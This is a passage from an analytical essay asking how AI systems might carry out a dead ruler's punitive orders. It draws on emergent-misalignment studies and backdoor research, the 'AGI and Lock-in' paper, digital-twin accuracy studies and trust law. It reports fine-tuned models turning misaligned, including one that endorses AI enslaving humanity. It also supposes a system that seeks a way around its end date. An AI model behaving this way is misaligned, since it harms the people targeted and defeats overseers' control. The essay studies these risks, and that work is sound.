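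Chance also affects what a model learns. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes models that had to work out which American president to imitate from cues that were missing from their training. In some training runs the models learned to do this perfectly, while in others they did no better than guessing, although the runs differed only in their random starting point and had similar training scores. If a ruler trained two copies of a system on the same records, one could learn a narrow rule and the other a broad one.

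### How consistent the bad character is

Narrow harmful training does not produce one consistent persona, which makes it harder to predict what a model will do afterwards. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data. The model gave harmful answers after training on each kind, but the results differed when it was asked to choose between descriptions of a misaligned AI system and a well-behaved one. After training on dangerous financial, medical or sports advice, it picked the misaligned system at least 96 per cent of the time. After training on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice, it picked the well-behaved system every time.

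When the model trained on insecure code was shown one of its own very harmful answers next to an alternative, it chose its own as the one it was more likely to give only 14 per cent of the time. An official therefore couldn't rely on asking the ruler's system whether it was still cruel.

Harmful training also makes the characters a model plays cruder and less stable. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models play 100 different people and answer a moral questionnaire ten times as each. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5, the ends of the scale, in 19 per cent of its answers. That share rose to 73 per cent after training on insecure code and to 48 per cent after training on secure code.

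Models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character. Across four model families, Costa and Vicente's measure of stability fell by 75 per cent after training on insecure code and by 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself. But large swings were much more common after the insecure training, when GPT-4o's answers varied by four or five points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with only 2 after the secure training.

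Such a system might act more like an erratic judge than a committed sadist, excusing one docker completely and giving the next the maximum sentence. That would give the ruler's subjects some protection against a patient campaign to make everyone suffer, but they could still be treated unjustly.

### What short answers leave out

Nearly all these experiments score single answers, and Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. A model can recommend in one sentence that AI enslave humanity, but doing it would take resources, years of planning, and the ability to keep the same aim from one day to the next. A model that gives such answers inconsistently may not have an aim that could last two centuries.

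An agent that runs for a long time could also do more harm than its rate of harmful answers would suggest. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in five and each answer is independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If an agent orders a wrongful arrest, that also changes the situation in which it makes its next decision, whereas a chatbot's bad answer may have no effect after the conversation ends.

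The agent's own records could also keep an otherwise dormant aim active. The ruler's agent would work every day with old case files, prison lists and sentencing forms, which resemble its training material. In the experiments, researchers had to add such cues deliberately.

A test question about Group B also introduces Group B into the conversation, so the model only has to decide how to treat it. Its answer can't show whether the model has a conditional aim or an existence aim. To find out, researchers would have to leave the model running in a simulated country with no traitors left, give it the power to search for more or create them, and wait without asking it anything.

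## Who interprets the aims after the ruler's death

A system that keeps running will eventually encounter a case the ruler never mentioned, and somebody or something has to decide whether the old order covers it. Dead rulers have usually lost control here because living people made that decision. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to stop Egyptians from worshipping any god but Aten. After he died, the old worship gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that he might have prevented this if he'd had a way to enforce his wishes.

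"AGI and Lock-in" argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let an institution pursue its founders' goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

### How an aim could last that long

The institution would need a more detailed record of its goals than writing provides. For example, we can't work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create, because they recorded too little of their views. A stored mind could answer new questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation, which is a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about borderline cases.

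Keeping several copies protects the record from damage. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a certain error, the chance that most copies contain it is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five. Spreading the copies around the world protects them from earthquakes and fires.

The institution also needs agents that will carry out its goals faithfully. Human officials want other things, such as status and survival, but designers might build AI systems without these competing desires. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would only have to solve an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could run slow, expensive checks.

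Finally, the institution has to survive its opponents. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself, its AI systems could watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. Finnveden and colleagues think only a few things could then end it, such as a more powerful alien civilisation or the exhaustion of usable resources.

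They argue that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful than they are about the other two parts of the argument, because they can't rule out every way a system's values might drift. But the ruler's system only has to last two centuries, so a much weaker version of the argument would be enough.

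### Settling a case the ruler never considered

Preserving an aim perfectly doesn't settle how it applies to new people. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that an ontological crisis could disturb a system's goals. Their main remedy is to keep a judge that has learned nothing since the beginning:

1. The institution stores a mind that holds the original values.
2. When a hard case arises, it starts several fresh copies of that mind and tells them only what they need to know. Each copy gets the facts and arguments in a different order.
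3. The copies discuss the case and vote, and the other systems follow their decision.
4. If the copies can't agree, the institution picks an option that is clearly not catastrophic and avoids the question in future.

Suppose the question is whether the dockers who now live by the harbour count as Velli. Some copies learn first that the dockers go on strike when food prices rise, and others learn first that they have no Velli ancestors. If the two groups reach different verdicts, this shows the institution that the order of the facts affected the result.

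But a vote corrects only the mistakes that the copies don't share. If every copy treats one Velli ancestor as enough, they will vote unanimously to punish 92 per cent of the population. The fallback option also depends on what the system classifies as catastrophic, which might include letting a traitor go free if the system has the ruler's aims.

The safeguards against drift could also prevent mercy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing a well-informed copy by giving a less-informed one a fair summary of its conclusions. If the less-informed copy is sure that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the well-informed copy's values have probably drifted. But a less-informed copy that still believed in the massacre might block a decision to spare the Velli, like the earlier self who could veto every change of heart. Finnveden and colleagues recognize part of this problem, noting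 that good decisions often sound terrible in summary, so the less-informed copy should need very strong grounds to object.

An institution that feared value drift enough could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress altogether. Even incoherent values could survive if nobody examined them.

### Four ways to interpret the ruler

The ruler could leave a written charter for the system to read literally. A literal reading tends to let an order lapse when it names one person, as with Osk. It works badly for the Velli, because the charter covers their descendants. The ruler's own great-great-grandchildren probably have Velli ancestors by now, and a literal reader would punish them too. The ruler would surely have exempted them, but didn't think to write that down.

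The ruler could instead have engineers train a system on the ruler's past decisions. Past conduct can be a fair guide to later conduct. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* describes a statistical model that predicted individual US justices' votes with 71.9 per cent accuracy from 1816 to 2015. But the justices chose among a few standard outcomes, and researchers could check each prediction against an actual vote. Predictions about a dead ruler can't be checked this way, because the ruler makes no more decisions. The ruler also never stopped punishing the Velli, so the records contain no example of stopping. Training on these records makes redirection to people who resemble those in them more likely, and the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that it could also lead to widening.

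A third possibility is to consult a replica of the ruler. A replica frozen at the moment of death would know the Velli as the people who lived by the harbour and went on strike, so it might mistake the dockers for them. A replica that kept learning might discover the mistake and lose interest in the dockers, or even forgive the Velli, but it might also make new enemies. Finnveden and colleagues point out that brain emulations pose a further problem because people's goals are partly about themselves. Two copies of a ruler who loved power might each want to be in charge and consider the other a traitor.

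The ruler could also tell the system to follow the ruler's extrapolated volition, or what the ruler would want after reflection. This favours letting the punitive aims lapse if the hatred rested on a mistake. But the system might wrongly predict what the ruler would conclude. This approach also conflicts with the safeguards against drift, which are meant to catch changes of mind.

| Arrangement | Outcome it favours | How it could go wrong |
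|---|---|---|
| Charter read literally | Lapse for named people; continued punishment for a lineage | It applies the words to people the ruler would have spared |
| System trained on the ruler's conduct | Redirection, possibly widening | It copies the punishments without the reasons |
| Replica frozen at death | Redirection | It mistakes new people for old enemies |
| Replica that goes on learning | Lapse or redirection, depending on what it learns | Whoever supplies its information can steer it |
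| What the ruler would want on reflection | Lapse, if the hatred rested on a mistake | Nobody can check the prediction |

### How well replicas predict living people

Researchers have begun to measure how closely AI replicas match the people they copy. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults, who also completed surveys, for two hours each. They then tested whether a language model given this material could predict answers it hadn't seen.

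| Predictor of a person's answers to a national social survey | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always answer the same question consistently, so the best replicas came fairly close to the practical limit of accuracy. However, the extra training used other participants' answers to the test questions, and nobody from the ruler's day can answer questions that arise two centuries later. The interviews and surveys also didn't improve predictions of what people did in economic games with real money, and a ruler's replica would have to predict decisions with real consequences.

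Other studies suggest that a replica can score well without capturing much about the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.748 for replicas built on detailed personal data, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) compares this with 0.746 for replicas given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann's own replicas, of 500 participants in a long-running German survey, reached an accuracy of 0.788 at best. The correlation between the replicas' answers and the participants' reached 0.59, compared with about 0.2 in the earlier study.

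*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise finds that models' personality predictions often stay close to what is typical of people in general, so a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual. The ruler's replica might therefore behave partly like an average person of the ruler's age and background. This could make it kinder than the ruler or give it prejudices the ruler didn't share.

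Survey researchers can also average over a thousand replicas, so some errors cancel out. The ruler has only one replica, and a single wrong answer about who counts as Velli would affect millions of people.

### Questions from after the ruler's death

Most of these tests check whether a replica can reproduce answers that the person gave at about the same time as the data used to build it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) confirms that existing benchmarks mainly test such held-out answers, or whether replicas reproduce known patterns of behaviour. No test found so far covers events after the subject's death, and a strict one is impossible because the person can no longer give answers to compare with the replica's.

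The closest substitute is to predict what living people say years later. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's answers to an American survey from 1986 to 2011 and asked them to predict the same people's answers in 2019. The best model was right 65 per cent of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more computing power for training. They tested only fairly small open models without the further training that chatbots receive, so today's strongest systems may do better. But the longest gap since a person's last answers was probably not much more than the eight years between the final two rounds, while the ruler's replica would have to predict answers 200 years later.

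A replica might also fail to account for how much time has passed. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built replicas of people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, then changed the date or the news in the instructions. For three of the four models, accuracy moved by no more than half a percentage point, even when the news was false. The models usually recognised the dates and events they were given, but this information did little to improve their predictions. A replica could be given the information that Dray had joined a federation, recognise it, and still answer as though Dray hadn't joined.

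Limiting a replica to what the ruler knew at death is also difficult, because the underlying model contains information about later events. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about American presidents. A character confined to its own lifetime should decline to answer questions about later presidents. The model that declined most often did so only 18.7 per cent of the time. Playing Marie Curie, it first said it did not know who the 46th president was, then claimed that her husband had just told her it was Joe Biden.

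These were older models, and they were tested on facts. A mistake about values would be harder to notice. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that models trained in the present may project present-day assumptions and norms onto the past. *Chronologic* (2026) introduces a benchmark for answering from a past point of view, but it asks models to answer as types of people, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, not as named individuals.

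People have already begun to consult a dead man about events after his death. Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese adviser on university admissions, died in March 2026, and independent developers soon released AI versions of him based on his books, interviews and speeches. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 115 social media posts about these personas. When a commenter doubted that one of them could keep up with changing job prospects, its developer proposed collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on them. Another commenter, who had used a persona, thought it merely repeated the user's preference in Zhang's voice.

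Shi and DiFranzo conclude that keeping a persona up to date gives living people control over what the dead person seems to recommend, though they didn't measure whether the advice matched what Zhang would have said. In the ruler's country, a minister who wanted to crush the dockers could describe them as Velli in reports to the replica. The ruler would then appear to have ordered the minister's policy.

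### When a dead donor's purpose fails

Courts have long dealt with instructions from the dead that no longer suit the circumstances. If someone leaves money to a charity for a purpose that later becomes impossible, a court may apply a doctrine called cy-près, Norman French for "as near as possible", and redirect the gift to a similar purpose. A fund for treating smallpox might go to patients with another infectious disease. But under the traditional rule, the court can do this only if the donor had a general charitable intention. If the donor cared only about the original purpose, the gift fails, and the property usually returns to the donor's heirs.

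The U.S. Supreme Court case *Evans v. Abney* (1970) shows how much this distinction matters. In his 1911 will, U.S. Senator Augustus Bacon left land to Macon, Georgia, for a park that only white people could use. The city enforced this restriction for some years, then let Black people in. Members of the park's all-white board of managers sued, and in 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that the park could not remain segregated.

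Georgia's courts then had to decide whether to remove the racial restriction or end the trust. Bacon had written that the races should be "forever separate" and that nobody should ever use the land for any other purpose. The courts concluded that segregation was essential to his plan and that he would rather have lost the park than integrated it. They refused to remove the restriction under cy-près, and the land went to his heirs. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1970. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day*, the park stayed closed and the site is now a strip mall.

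Justice William O. Douglas read the same will and disagreed. Bacon had left the city every interest in the land and said nothing about returning it to his family. Douglas thought a park open to everyone would carry out more of Bacon's purpose than no park, since white people could still use it. Giving the land to the heirs wouldn't even guarantee segregation, because the law would require any theatre or restaurant built there to serve Black customers.

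The majority's reasoning, applied to the ruler, oddly makes the most rigid orders the most likely to lapse. If the ruler wrote that only Osk should suffer for the mutiny, an interpreter has no wider purpose to apply to anyone else. If the ruler explained that Osk must suffer so that no general would ever defy the state again, the interpreter can treat this as a general intention and redirect the order at living generals. Explaining an order can therefore make it more dangerous, although the explanation would also help a system detect when the order's purpose no longer applied.

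The Black residents who wanted to keep the park open argued that the courts should resolve any doubt about Bacon's wishes in favour of saving the trust. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution didn't require this. The residents' rule is appealing for charities, because saving the gift usually helps somebody. For punitive aims, the humane rule would be to let an order lapse unless it clearly covers the case.

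The comparison is imperfect. Bacon's purpose failed because the law forbade it, while his intended beneficiaries still existed. Cy-près is also meant to preserve charitable gifts, not plans to persecute people. And a court oversaw Bacon's trustees, whereas an institution that dominated the world would have no such oversight.

Under trust law, someone receives the land when a trust fails. Someone likewise takes over the prisons, informers and files when a ruler's punitive aim lapses, and may use them against their own enemies.

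### An enemy named in a dictator's testament

In the early hours of 29 April 1945, as Soviet troops closed in on his bunker, Hitler blamed the war on "international Jewry and its helpers" in *Adolf Hitler's Final Political Testament*. He predicted that hatred of them would grow over the centuries. He ordered Germany's leaders to uphold the race laws and show Jews "merciless opposition". To carry on his work, he appointed a new government with Karl Dönitz as president, Joseph Goebbels as chancellor and Martin Bormann as party minister.

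The government Hitler named in his testament had almost no chance to act. The Wire's *As in Life so in His Death* recounts that Hitler died about 36 hours after signing it, Goebbels died the next day, and Bormann the day after that, probably while fleeing the Red Army. Germany surrendered within ten days of the signing. The Allies arrested Dönitz's government later in May, and the occupying powers repealed the race laws that September.

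Some of Hitler's closest deputies had stopped following him even before he died. In his testament, he expelled Hermann Göring and Heinrich Himmler from the party for negotiating secretly with the enemy. A faithful machine would not have negotiated, fled or killed itself, but the Allied armies would still have taken Berlin and could have switched it off. Finnveden and colleagues' argument requires an institution that can defend itself, so a machine executor would matter most to a ruler who died undefeated.

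The outcome would also depend on how such a machine interpreted the testament. The conspiracy Hitler described didn't exist, so a literal reader with accurate information might conclude that the order had no target. But a system trained on his regime's conduct would have learned to murder people for their ancestry. And since Hitler never defined the "helpers", an interpreter who wanted new victims could include almost anyone.

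### What a machine executor would change

An AI system could question the ruler before the ruler died. Finnveden and colleagues imagine AI systems spending a long time with an institution's founders, asking how to interpret its goals in many borderline cases. The system might ask whether a child with one Velli great-grandparent is Velli, or what should happen if Dray joins a federation.

The ruler couldn't answer every question. If ten yes-or-no facts about a person might matter, such as whether they speak Velli or live by the harbour, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of person, and the ruler could judge them all in about 17 hours at a minute each. With 30 such facts there are more than a billion kinds, and the machine would have to guess most of the answers. It would do better to ask the ruler what to do when no targets remain, since one clear answer could settle many later cases.

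A machine could also combine jobs that people usually divide. The dispute over Bacon's park involved the city, the managers, the heirs, the Black residents of Macon and several courts, and the dissenting judges published their reasons. If one system held the ruler's orders, interpreted them and carried them out, nobody could argue the Velli's side. Designers could separate these jobs by having one system carry out the orders and an independent court decide whether they still apply, but this would help only if the court could stop the system.

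The ruler could avoid much of the problem by setting an end date. A system can easily check whether a date has passed, whereas it may need a theory of ancestry to determine who is Velli. But if the system had come to pursue the punishment for its own sake, it would have a reason to look for a way around the date.
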